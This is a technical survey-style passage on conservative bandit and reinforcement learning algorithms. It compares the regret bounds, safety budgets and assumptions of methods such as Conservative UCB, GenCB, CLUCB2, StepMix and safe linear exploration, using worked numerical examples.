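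If the average is above the threshold, the first part is negative, but the uncertainty in the second part outweighs it at first. Because $n_a$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n_a}$, the expression reaches a maximum and then falls. In the two-action example, it peaked at about 18 after some 56 trials, and 367 default rounds at 0.05 each were enough to offset it. For an action better than the default, the maximum is at most of order $L/(\Delta_0 - \Delta_a)$.

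Adding these limits and dividing by $\alpha\mu_0$ bounds the number of default rounds. Each default round adds $\Delta_0$ to the regret, which gives the sum in the detailed bound. The length of the run affects the bound only through $L$, because the learner needs slightly wider margins to stay correct over more rounds.

### No method can do much better

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If a learner satisfies the percentage rule for every possible set of alternatives, then its expected regret for some set is at least of order

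$$\max\left\{\sqrt{KT},\; \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0}\right\},$$

provided the run is long enough and $\mu_0$ is not too close to 0 or 1. This matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms, so in the worst case the added cost is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues later refined it to take account of $\Delta_0$.

The safety term follows from the same reasoning as Lattimore's bound of $TK/B$ for a learner that may lose at most $B$ to the default. After $T$ rounds the percentage rule permits a loss of $B = \alpha\mu_0 T$, and substituting this gives

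$$\frac{TK}{B} = \frac{TK}{\alpha\mu_0 T} = \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The unavoidable regret from the safety constraint does not depend on the length of the run. A longer run increases the regret from missing a small improvement, but it also allows more trials to find one, and the two effects cancel. With ten pages and $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$, this regret is about 200, ignoring constants, for either ten thousand or ten million visitors. With a constant limit on losses, the regret would be a thousand times larger for ten million visitors than for ten thousand.

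Ignoring constants, the safety term is larger than $\sqrt{KT}$ only when the permitted loss over the whole run is smaller than an ordinary learner's regret. With ten pages and a default that earns 0.5 per visitor, Zonlex's 10% rule permits a loss of 50 over 1,000 visitors. Ordinary regret is about 100, so the safety term contributes most of the regret. Over a million visitors, the permitted loss is 50,000 and ordinary regret is about 3,200, so safety adds little to the total.

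Checking the rule in every round restricts what the learner can do early on, but it doesn't raise the worst-case rate, because the lower bound already applies when the rule must hold only at the end of the run. Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS has the same order of regret when its limit is set to $\alpha\mu_0 T$, but it can use much of that allowance in the first few rounds. It would suit a company that closes its accounts once, after five years, but not one that must pay bills every month.

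### Adversarial rewards

When rewards are adversarial, past averages don't predict future ones, so the learner cannot use confidence bounds to estimate its budget. In Wu and colleagues' adversarial version, the rule counts the rewards actually received and the default's reward is a known constant, so the learner can calculate its budget exactly. Before each round, the learner checks whether it would still satisfy the rule if the next reward were 0. If so, it follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm; otherwise, it plays the default.

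This satisfies the rule with certainty, because the learner never takes a risk it cannot cover. To bound the regret, suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret is at most about $\sqrt{Kt}$ after $t$ rounds. Once $\alpha\mu_0 t$ exceeds this amount, the learner can always afford another trial. That happens when

$$\alpha\mu_0\, t = \sqrt{Kt}, \quad \text{or} \quad t = \frac{K}{(\alpha\mu_0)^2}.$$

After that the learner never needs the default again. The proof allows for a loss of 1 in every earlier round, so the added regret is of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, up to logarithms. With ten pages and $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$, this is 4,000, compared with 200 for stochastic rewards.

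The constants and logarithms make the actual guarantee much weaker. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a million rounds, the added term in the bound is about 500 million. The bound is not useful for runs shorter than about a billion rounds.

In the stochastic proof, a large $\Delta_0$ means that each default round adds more regret, but also that the better action's extra reward soon offsets the losses from trying it. An adversary can break this link by giving the better action ordinary rewards at first and high rewards later. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the higher regret bound comes from their algorithm, a loose proof or the problem itself.

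The question still appears to be open. Hu and colleagues' October 2026 review of related work describes several later methods for stochastic rewards, but none that closes this gap. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) keeps the loss relative to the default nearly constant against adversarial rewards, even when feedback arrives late. But it requires a default that plays every action with positive probability, so the result doesn't apply to a single trusted action.

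A weaker version of the question does have an answer. Suppose the rule has to hold only for the expected total, averaged over the learner's random choices, and the adversary fixes all rewards in advance. Lattimore's adversarial algorithm can then avoid the quadratic cost if the learner restarts it at suitable times:

- Play the default for the first $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds.
- Start the algorithm afresh each time the number of rounds doubles. In the stretch that begins after $t$ rounds, limit its expected loss to the default to $\alpha\mu_0 t/2$.
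- Switch to an ordinary adversarial algorithm once its regret fits within that limit, after about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ rounds.

The limits double from one stretch to the next, so together they add up to less than $\alpha\mu_0 t$, and the expected total satisfies the rule throughout. Each stretch before the switch has regret of order

$$\frac{tK}{\alpha\mu_0 t/2} = \frac{2K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

up to logarithms. There are only about $\log(1/(\alpha\mu_0))$ such stretches, or four or five in the example, so the total added cost is again $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ up to logarithms.

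This does not answer Wu and colleagues' question, because they require the rule to hold for the rewards received in every run. Chance can change a learner's total reward by about $\sqrt{t}$. During the first 400 rounds, that is more than the permitted loss of $0.05t$.

### Limiting the loss in rewards actually received

For stochastic rewards, Conservative UCB applies the loss limit to the sum of the average rewards of the actions it chooses, not to the rewards received. A reviewer for ICML, which published *Conservative Bandits*, argued that if the manager needs a certain amount of cash, the limit should apply to the rewards received.

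Du, Wang and Huang (2021) impose this stricter limit in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*. Their method, GenCB, can make any of several standard bandit algorithms safe. It uses the same check as Wu and colleagues' adversarial method, so the guarantee holds with certainty and there is no $\delta$ to choose.

This rule is stricter but easier to check, because the learner sees its own rewards and doesn't have to infer any averages. In the two-action example, GenCB also makes its first trial in round 10. It receives a reward of 0.9, which is enough for the rule to allow another trial, and it never plays the default again. It loses 3.6 in its nine default rounds, compared with Conservative UCB's loss of 147.

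Du and colleagues prove that the expected regret from default rounds stays below a constant that does not depend on the length of the run, whereas the corresponding bound for Conservative UCB grows like $\log T$. But the constant depends on the gaps between the alternatives and becomes large when the best two are nearly equal.

GenCB requires rewards to have a known minimum, here 0, so that the learner can plan for the worst case. It also requires the default to pay a known constant amount, or at least to stay within a known range above 0. Du and colleagues give the example of a bank deposit with a fixed interest rate as the default and stocks as the alternatives.

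A web page does not meet this assumption, because most visitors don't click. Suppose the default earns a click from half its visitors. It averages 50 clicks from the first 100 visitors, but about 14% of the time it gets fewer than 45. Zonlex could then miss a target of 90% of the default's average without running any experiments. Zonlex would come closer to meeting the assumption if it treated a whole day's revenue as one round, but it would have far fewer rounds to learn from.

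The method also assumes that at least one alternative is better than the default. The standard algorithm chooses only among the alternatives, and GenCB uses it whenever the budget allows. If the only alternative is worthless, GenCB tries it once every ten rounds forever, and over a million visitors it loses the full 50,000 that the rule permits. Conservative UCB stops using the alternative after 159 trials because the default is one of its candidates. Including the default in the standard algorithm's list would fix this.

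When the limit applies to received rewards, luck also affects the budget. If a poor page gets a click on its first trial, the budget rises by 0.55 and the learner can run another trial at once. This makes sense for a company that has earned the money, but the sum of the averages may fall below 90% of the default's. *SHPRR* (2026) also limits the shortfall in received rewards, but with a fixed budget and a default that the learner cannot play. The learner can refill its budget only by receiving rewards above the default's average.

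### Spending a surplus on one very bad action

The main objection to the percentage guarantee is that it allows serious harm after a long run of good results. After a million default rounds, the budget in the running example is 50,000. The learner could then show a completely broken page to 111,000 visitors in a row without violating the guarantee. BudgetFirst is most exposed to this because it saves a large budget and then stops checking. Conservative UCB usually spends its budget as it arrives, but it can also build up a large surplus once it has found a good action.

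Khezeli and Bitar's per-round guarantee prevents this. They describe the gap between the default's reward and the minimum they allow as an exploration budget for a single round. The learner cannot save any of it for later.

Some harms, including lost revenue, do add up. If Zonlex loses 100 clicks today after gaining 100 more than usual last week, it is no worse off than if neither had happened. A limit on each page view would rule out useful experiments for no financial benefit. Zonlex could also reset the budget to zero every week, which would prevent a long build-up and still give the learner a new allowance each week.

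Chen and colleagues object that a limit on averages can let a learner take an unsafe action indefinitely. This objection is weaker here because an action that harms the total also increases the regret, so a learner with low regret has to stop taking it.

This reply works only if the reward includes all the harm. Another ICML reviewer pointed out that bad service in an early period could ruin a company, and a count of clicks doesn't show how many customers will never come back. Suppose a faulty page could lead to a lawsuit as harmful as losing 10,000 clicks. A learner that prepares for the worst would have to build up that much allowed loss before its first trial, which would take about 200,000 default rounds at 0.05 clicks per round.

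Du and colleagues offer a partial remedy for large swings in reward. They replace the average reward with a score equal to $\rho$ times the average minus the variance, and require this score to stay close to the default's. But their guarantee requires $\rho$ to be above $2/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 40 in the running example. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so variance lowers an action's score no more than a drop of about 0.006 in its average reward would.

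For patients, the reply fails altogether, because one person's recovery doesn't make up for harm to another.

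## Extending the percentage guarantee to contexts and multi-step decisions

So far the percentage guarantee has compared the learner with a single default action. But a web company usually knows something about each visitor, and the best page may differ between visitors. Suppose half of them use phones and half use computers. Page A earns 0.6 per phone visitor and 0.4 per computer visitor, and page B earns the reverse. Either page alone earns 0.5 on average, while choosing by device earns 0.6. A learner that always shows page A has no regret against the best fixed action, yet over a million visitors it earns 100,000 less than one that chooses by device.

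The context is whatever the learner knows before it chooses, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for each context. In contextual problems, the learner therefore competes with the best policy. If $\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in the context of round $t$, the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\Bigr).$$

The default is usually a policy too, since a company's current system may already treat phones and computers differently. The percentage rule has the same form, but $\mu_t(0)$ is now the default's expected reward in that round's context.

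With two kinds of visitor, the learner could estimate each page's average reward separately for each kind. If it knows each visitor's age, location and browsing history, every visitor may be different, so it needs an assumption that links rewards in one context to rewards in another.

### Conservative linear UCB

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni and colleagues assume that rewards are linear. A list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each action in each context, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them:

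$$\mu_t(a) = \langle \theta, \phi_t(a) \rangle.$$

The weights $\theta$ are unknown but the same in every round. For Zonlex, the features might include whether the visitor uses a phone, the length of the page and the product of the two. Clicks on one short page then help the learner predict clicks on other short pages, including ones it has never shown.

Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB or CLUCB, estimates the weights by regression on the rounds in which it experimented. Around the estimate it computes a confidence region $C_t$, which contains the true weights in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The candidate $c_t$ is the action that would earn most under the most favourable weights in the region. The learner plays it only if the percentage rule would hold under the least favourable weights:

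$$\min_{\theta \in C_t} \Bigl\langle \theta,\; \phi_t(c_t) + \sum_{s \in E} \phi_s(a_s) \Bigr\rangle + \sum_{s \in D} \mu_s(0) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_s(0).$$

Here $E$ is the set of earlier rounds in which the learner experimented, and $D$ is the set in which it played the default. If the check fails, the learner plays the default.

Conservative UCB, the earlier algorithm for unrelated actions, adds up a separate worst case for each action. CLUCB uses the single set of weights that is worst for the whole history, so its worst case never has phone users disliking short pages in one round and liking them in the next.

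The check uses the default's average reward in every context, which Kazerouni and colleagues at first assume the learner knows. But a company may know its overall click rate precisely and still predict badly for an unusual visitor. Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version that estimates the default's rewards as it runs, though it loses somewhat more reward to the safety requirement.

The safety cost does not grow with the length of the run. Let $r$ be the lowest average reward of the default in any context, and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between the default and the best action. As for Conservative UCB, the proof looks at the last round in which the learner plays the default. Suppose the learner has played the default $n$ times before that round and chosen $m$ candidates, including the one it has just rejected. The failed check implies, up to constants inside the logarithm, that

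$$\alpha r\, n \;\le\; c\,d\sqrt{m}\,\log m - (\Delta + \alpha r)\,m.$$

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about the weights. The right side again has a maximum, which here does not depend on $T$, so the number of default rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r(\alpha r + \Delta)},$$

up to logarithms. Outside the default rounds, the regret is that of ordinary linear UCB, of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms.

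The constant is very large. With four features, weights and features of length at most 1, rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha r = 0.05$, $\Delta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and the usual settings, the explicit bound permits about 56 million default rounds. The bound proves that the learner eventually stops needing the default, but a company with a million visitors can't use it to predict when that will happen.

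### Wasting fewer rounds on the default

CLUCB falls back on the default more often than the rule requires, because it underestimates the reward from its exploratory actions. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) change how the algorithm checks the rule and how it chooses actions. They call their version CLUCB2, a name Kazerouni and colleagues had already given to their algorithm for a default whose reward is unknown.

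CLUCB2 starts from the rewards that the learner actually received in its $m$ experiments and subtracts a margin for luck:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2mL} + \tfrac{2}{3}L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{3m^2}{\delta},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in a single reward. The true averages add up to at least the received total minus this margin, with high probability. The margin doesn't depend on the number of features, because estimating a total does not require estimating each weight. CLUCB's margin can grow like $\sqrt{dm}$.

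For 1,000 experiments with 20 features, $\delta = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the new margin is about 112, while CLUCB's can be as large as 270. If each default round adds 0.05 to the safety budget, it would take about 3,200 default rounds to make up the difference. With only one or two features, CLUCB's margin can be smaller, and Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their check is always tighter. The learner still needs the confidence region to judge the next action, because that action has not yet produced a reward.

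CLUCB2 also changes what happens when the most promising action is too risky. CLUCB plays the default in that case, while CLUCB2 plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass the check, unless that bound is below the default's reward. Suppose the default earns 0.5 and three alternatives have confidence intervals of 0.1 to 0.9, 0.4 to 0.8, and 0.48 to 0.55. If the budget covers a loss of 0.1 but not 0.4, CLUCB2 plays the second alternative. Wu and colleagues' variant would play the third, which has the highest lower bound but can beat the default by at most 0.05.

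These changes reduce the main constant in the number of default rounds from 114 to 48, but they do not improve the order of the regret bound. The larger gains that Garcelon and colleagues report come from experiments.

They also study a manager who looks at the results only every $N$ rounds. The learner may then fall below the required total between reviews, as long as playing the default until the next review would make up the difference. With reviews every 10,000 visitors and a default that earns 0.5 per visitor, a 10% rule allows the learner to try a page that earns nothing on the first 1,000 visitors, since the remaining 9,000 default rounds earn exactly the required 4,500. If the reviews are far enough apart, the safety term in the regret bound disappears. The relaxed rule requires fixed review dates, or at least a known minimum time between reviews. If the manager may look at any time,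 the original rule applies.

### Rewards that are not linear

Clicks may depend on combinations of features that nobody thought to include in the linear model. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) replace that model with any regression method that predicts each action's reward and updates after each observation. They assume that the true average reward is one of the functions the method can fit.

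For a class as flexible as neural networks, it is hard to compute a region that contains the true function. The learner therefore explores by inverse gap weighting. It finds the action with the highest predicted reward and gives every other action the probability

$$p_t(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma_t \times \text{(predicted gap to the best)}}.$$

The action with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. If three pages have predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and $\gamma_t = 100$, their probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%. The parameter $\gamma_t$ grows with the number of experiments, so the learner tries pages with lower predicted rewards less and less often.

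For the safety check, let $Q$ be an upper limit on how much the method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class. If $Q$ is small, then with high probability the squared differences between predictions and true averages add up to little more than $Q$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $m$ errors whose squares add up to $Q$ have a sum of at most $\sqrt{mQ}$. The learner allows for an error of $16\sqrt{m(Q + \ln(4/\delta))}$ in its predicted total and plays the default if an error that large could break the rule.

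Deb and colleagues write the rule in terms of costs, allowing the learner's total cost to exceed the default's by at most a fraction $\alpha$. If the cost is 1 minus the reward, this is the same as the earlier rule for a default that earns 0.5, but looser for one that earns less. For a page that earns 0.05 per visitor, the cost is 0.95 and a 10% rule permits an extra cost of 0.095. This is more than the page earns, so a learner that got no clicks at all would still satisfy the rule.

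Let $\ell$ be the default's lowest cost in any round. With squared loss, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KTQ} + \frac{KQ}{\alpha\ell(\alpha\ell + \Delta)},$$

leaving out terms for $\delta$. The second part is the cost of safety. It has the same shape as CLUCB's but grows with $Q$, which may depend on the length of the run.

A second algorithm uses the KL loss, which for a reward $x$ and a prediction $\hat{x}$ is

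$$x\ln\frac{1}{\hat{x}} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1}{1-\hat{x}}.$$

This penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. If $Q'$ is the corresponding limit on excess KL loss and $L^*$ the total cost of the best policy, the expected regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K L^* \log L^*\, Q'} + \frac{KQ'}{\alpha\ell(\alpha\ell + \Delta)},$$

with one more logarithmic factor in the safety term. The bound is useful when the best policy is nearly perfect. If it earns 0.99 per round, then $L^*$ is 10,000 over a million rounds. Replacing $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$ with $\sqrt{L^*\ln L^*} \approx 300$ cuts the first term by about two thirds, if $Q$ and $Q'$ are similar. For click rates of a few percent, $L^*$ is almost as large as $T$ and the bound gains nothing.

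For neural networks trained by online gradient descent, $Q$ and $Q'$ grow only like $\log T$, so both safety terms grow slowly. This result needs several assumptions:

- The network is very wide, starts from random weights and uses smooth activation functions.
- Training keeps the weights close to their starting values, and the learner averages the predictions of about $\log T$ randomly perturbed copies of the network.
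- A matrix that measures how similarly the network responds to different inputs, the neural tangent kernel matrix, is positive definite. Deb and colleagues note that this holds if no two inputs overlap.

The last condition fails if a website shows the same page to two visitors with identical features. The networks in Deb and colleagues' experiments had a width of 100, a non-smooth activation function and no perturbation, so the theorem doesn't cover them either.

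The safety check is also very cautious early on. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $Q = 1$, the smallest value the theorem allows, the margin for 1,000 experiments is about 1,340. Assuming that all 1,000 earned nothing would be less cautious, and this remains true until the learner has made about 1,800 experiments. Deb and colleagues considered a check based on received rewards, like CLUCB2's, but could not then bound how often their learner plays the default.

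### Decisions that change later situations

In all these problems, the learner's choice has no effect on the next context. A doctor's choice of drug, however, changes the patient's condition and so the options the next day. Reinforcement learning usually describes such problems as a Markov decision process with $S$ states. The current state and the chosen action determine the average reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the episodic version, the learner acts for $H$ steps and then starts again from the same initial state.

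Restarting at the beginning of each episode makes the percentage rule easy to extend, with policies replacing actions and episodes replacing rounds. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to compute a lower bound on a new policy's reward in an episode. The learner then applies the usual safety-budget check. The number of episodes in which it uses the default policy grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

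This rule restricts the learning process but not the final policy. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts it with constrained Markov decision processes, where the final policy must also satisfy separate limits and so may earn less than the best unrestricted policy.

### How much the default must earn first

Yang and colleagues found a calculation that covers all these settings. Suppose an ordinary learner has regret of at most $C\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ rounds or episodes, and let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the default's average reward $\mu_0$ and the best policy's. The percentage rule sets its minimum at $\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0$ per round below the best policy. After $m$ rounds of free exploration, the ordinary learner can therefore be below the required total by at most

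$$C\sqrt{m} - (\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)\,m.$$

Its maximum, at the most expensive stage of exploration, is

$$B = \frac{C^2}{4(\Delta_0 + \alpha\mu_0)}.$$

If the learner first plays the default for $B/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds, it builds up a safety budget of $B$ and can then explore freely for the rest of the run.

For ten unrelated pages, $C$ is about $\sqrt{10}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_0 = 0.1$, the budget is about 17 and the warm-up lasts about 330 rounds. For a million visitors, BudgetFirst needs a warm-up of 63,000 rounds because it saves enough to cover the ordinary learner's regret over the entire run. The short warm-up requires knowing $\Delta_0$. Yang and colleagues' second algorithm doesn't require this because it checks lower confidence bounds as it runs, and its regret is of the same order.

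The same expression gives a lower bound. Suppose that on some problem no learner can keep its regret below $\xi\sqrt{m}$. A learner that explores must then pass through the most expensive stage, and it can pay for this only by playing the default. If it avoids exploring, it plays the default even more. In either case, its worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\max\left\{\xi\sqrt{T},\; \frac{\xi^2\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0 + \Delta_0)}\right\}$$

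once the run is long enough. A known lower bound for ordinary learning thus becomes one for safe learning, with no need to construct a new hard problem. In the table, every safety cost is a multiple of $\Delta_0/(\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0))$, and for the last two rows $T$ counts episodes.

| Setting | Unavoidable ordinary regret | Multiple in the unavoidable safety cost | Multiple achieved, up to logarithms |
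|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ unrelated actions | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $K$ | $K$ |
| Linear rewards, $d$ features | $d\sqrt{T}$ | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |
| $S$ states, $K$ actions, $H$ steps | $\sqrt{H^3SKT}$ | $H^3SK$ | $H^3SK$ |
| Many states, linear in $d$ features | $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$ | $d^2H^3$ | $d^3H^4$ |

CLUCB and CLUCB2 already match the bound for linear rewards. With 10,000 pages and ten features, the linear model lowers the multiple from 10,000 to 100. For finitely many states, the analysis of Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm gives $H^5S^2K$, and Yang and colleagues improve this to the best possible rate. The gap in the last row comes from the ordinary algorithm they build on.

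These lower bounds assume that the default is uninformative. In the formal model for multi-step problems, running the default gives a fixed reward and ends the episode at once, so the learner sees no states. But a hospital's standard treatment does show how patients respond, and a learner that uses this information may need to explore less.

### Protecting each episode

If each episode treats a different patient, the percentage rule may let one patient bear most of the loss. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives each episode its own exploration budget $\eta$, and no budget carries over between episodes.

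The loss from an action is how much lower the expected reward is if the learner takes that action and then follows the baseline, rather than following the baseline immediately. Each loss counts against the budget $\eta$, and a later improvement doesn't cancel it. If three actions for one patient change the expected reward by −0.5, +0.8 and −0.7, they use 1.2 of the budget. The baseline is a cautious policy that the learner recomputes from all the data after each episode, so once it has good evidence for a better treatment, actions for later patients are compared with that treatment.

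An obvious method is to explore from the start of each episode until the budget runs low and then follow the baseline. This can fail badly, because the learner may never explore states that occur only late in an episode, and its regret can then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Xu and colleagues instead spread one exploratory episode over several real ones:

1. Follow an ordinary optimistic policy until the estimated loss exceeds $\eta/2$.
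2. Record the current state and follow the baseline for the rest of the episode.
3. In the next episode, follow the baseline until that state occurs again, then resume exploring.
4. Once the exploratory pieces add up to $H$ steps, treat them as one complete episode and update the optimistic policy.

The pieces have the same distribution as an uninterrupted episode under the optimistic policy, so the standard analysis applies to them. The regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, as it does without the constraint. But the constraint multiplies the regret bound by a large factor instead of adding a fixed term. With ten states, five actions, 20 steps per episode, $\eta = 2$ and a million episodes, the safety term in the bound is thousands of times the ordinary one.

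The method also relies on two strong assumptions. No single action may have a cost above $\eta/2$, so that the step that takes the total past half the budget cannot take it past the full budget. Every policy must also get from any state to any other in at most $H/2$ steps on average, because otherwise the learner might wait indefinitely for the recorded state. Under any policy, at least one of the $S$ states occurs no more than once every $S$ steps on average, so the episode length $H$ must be at least $2(S-1)$, which is 198 steps for a model with 100 states. The second assumption also rules out medical models that include death as a state, because a patient cannot leave that state.

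A weaker rule for each episode needs neither assumption. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the policy in every episode have an expected reward of at least a fixed floor. Its algorithm, StepMix, starts with policies that follow the default for the first $h$ steps and an optimistic policy afterwards. It finds the smallest $h$ for which the lower bound on the policy's expected reward meets the floor. It then mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier, so that the mixture's lower bound equals the floor.

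As the estimates improve, the learner switches earlier in the episode, and after a limited number of episodes it no longer needs the default. The safety requirement therefore adds an amount of regret that does not grow with the number of episodes. If the floor is $\kappa$ below the default's expected reward, the main part of this added regret is of order $H^3SK\Delta_0/\kappa^2$. This exceeds Yang and colleagues' lower bound for the more lenient cumulative rule by a factor of $1 + \Delta_0/\kappa$, which is small unless the default is far below the best policy.

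The floor applies only to an average, so one patient may still receive a harmful action that the policy chooses with low probability. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, that action would count in full.

### When a bad state cannot be left

Many systems never restart. A factory, for example, keeps using the same machine from one day to the next, so a mistake today can reduce what the default earns tomorrow. An action that looks safe on its own can still lead to a state from which even the default recovers poorly.

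Suppose the default earns 0.5 per step on a healthy machine and 0.3 on a damaged one, and the 10% rule requires 0.45. On the healthy machine, each default step adds 0.05 to the safety budget. After the learner damages the machine, each default step reduces the budget by 0.15, because the rule still compares the learner with a default that never caused the damage. If the machine cannot be repaired and no other policy earns more, a budget of 15 lasts 100 steps. A larger budget lasts longer, but in a long enough run the learner always breaks the rule, even if it returns to the default.

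Garcelon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the process is ergodic, meaning that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so damage is temporary. Their regret bound depends on the worst-case diameter, which is the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. Bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning depend only on the time under the fastest policy, which is usually much shorter.

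Their learner compares its expected total reward, given the policies it has run, with the default's expected total from the original starting state. A new policy may begin in a bad state and need time to recover, so the learner can't estimate its total by multiplying its long-run average by the number of steps. Each time the learner switches policies, it sets aside enough budget to cover the possible loss during recovery. If recovery can take 200 steps, this may be as much as 200 units of reward, the equivalent of 4,000 default steps at 0.05 each.

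The number of switches can grow like $\sqrt{T}$, and the bound on the number of default steps grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. The total regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step goes to zero. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether safe learning without restarts requires ergodicity and a dependence on the worst-case diameter.

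## Keeping every action safe when actions resemble one another

The two-world proof shows that a learner cannot keep every action safe and still do well when the actions are unrelated. But nearby settings on a scale, such as doses or temperatures, usually have similar effects, so the learner can start very close to the default and use each result to judge settings further away.

### Small steps around the default

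Suppose a machine's dial runs from 0 to 1. The default setting, 0, earns 0.5 on average, and the learner knows this. It also knows that the average reward changes along a straight line:

$$\mu(x) = 0.5 + \theta x.$$

The slope $\theta$ is unknown. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\theta$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and setting 1 could earn anything from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every setting the learner tries must earn at least 0.45 on average.

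The default is 0.05 above this floor. Even if the decline is as steep as possible, setting 0.1 earns 0.45, so the learner can start there. Later, if its lower confidence bound on the slope is a negative number $\theta_{\text{low}}$, it can try settings up to $0.05/|\theta_{\text{low}}|$.

Each reward is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The standard error of the estimated slope is then $0.5/\sqrt{\sum x_t^2}$, and we allow three standard errors either way. (A bound that holds in all rounds at once would be somewhat wider.) Suppose the true slope is 0.4, so setting 1 earns 0.9, and suppose for simplicity that the estimate is always exactly right. If the learner always tries the highest setting it knows to be safe, the safe range grows roughly as follows:

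| Trials so far | Lower bound on the slope | Highest setting known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 278 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 364 | −0.35 | 0.14 |
| 430 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 454 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 459 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

The growth speeds up because a trial twice as far from the default gives four times as much evidence about the slope. The learner loses about 160 relative to setting 1 before reaching it, and nothing afterwards. With the same rewards but two unrelated actions, a safe learner lost at least 396 in 1,000 rounds, and the loss kept growing.

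If the slope is −0.5 instead, setting 1 earns nothing, and the learner never tries a setting near it. It stays at 0.1, earning 0.45 per trial, for about 900 trials. By then the upper bound on the slope has fallen below zero, and the learner returns to the default, having lost a total of 45 relative to the default.

Learning requires some permitted shortfall, because with $\alpha = 0$ the learner can never leave the default. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first step is only 0.01 and each trial gives a hundredth as much evidence, so the learner needs about 27,800 trials in place of the first 278.

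### Mixing exploration into the default

Moradipari and colleagues solve the version with many features, in which the average reward is $\langle x, \theta\rangle$ for an action $x$ and unknown weights $\theta$. They assume that any blend of two actions is itself an action, as with the amounts of several drugs in a mixture. When their learner needs more information, it shifts the default $x_b$ slightly in a random direction $\zeta_t$ of length 1:

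$$x_t = (1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta_t.$$

The learner plays a blend of a safe action and a dangerous one, rather than choosing one of them at random, so the guarantee covers every action it takes.

To choose $\rho$, suppose the weights have length at most $S$. The random direction then earns at least $-S$, and the blend earns at least $r_b - \rho(r_b + S)$, where $r_b$ is the default's reward. If $r_b$ always lies between $r_l$ and $r_h$, setting

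$$\rho = \frac{\alpha r_l}{S + r_h}$$

keeps the blend above $(1-\alpha)r_b$ whatever the weights are. In one of the paper's examples, the default earns 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.2$, so the floor is 0.4. With $S = r_h = 1$, $\rho$ is 0.05 and the blends earn 0.475 on average and never less than 0.425.

The learner also uses Thompson sampling to look for an action better than the default. It draws random weights near its current estimate and, among the actions whose lower confidence bound meets the floor, finds the one that would earn the most under those weights. It plays that action if it has enough data in every direction of the feature space, and otherwise plays another blend.

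"Enough" means that the margin of error for any action's reward is at most $(\kappa + \alpha r_l)/2$, where $\kappa$ is a known minimum gap between the best action and the default. (The learner can use $\kappa = 0$ if it knows of no such gap.) This requirement prevents the learner from settling for a small set of safe actions that excludes the best one. The estimate for the best action may be one margin too low, and its lower bound is another margin below that, so the lower bound is at least

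$$r_b + \kappa - (\kappa + \alpha r_l) \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_b.$$

The best action therefore always passes the safety check, and the usual regret analysis applies. For a fixed number of features, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}\log^{3/2} T$, the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety rule. With $d$ features, a UCB version achieves regret of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$.

The number of blended rounds grows only like $\log T$, because each one adds, on average, a fixed amount of evidence in every direction, and the total evidence required grows like $\log T$. Khezeli and Bitar's earlier bound on the number of such rounds was of order $\sqrt{T}$.

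The constants are again large. In the example with a floor of 0.4, the condition as written requires more than 50,000 blended rounds. The paper's plot of that example shows rewards rising within 3,000 rounds, so the simulation apparently used a looser condition.

If the learner doesn't know the default's reward, it compares the worst plausible reward of an action with the best plausible reward of the default. This multiplies the bound on blended rounds by about $(2-\alpha)^2$, which is at most 4.

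### Sharing data across tasks

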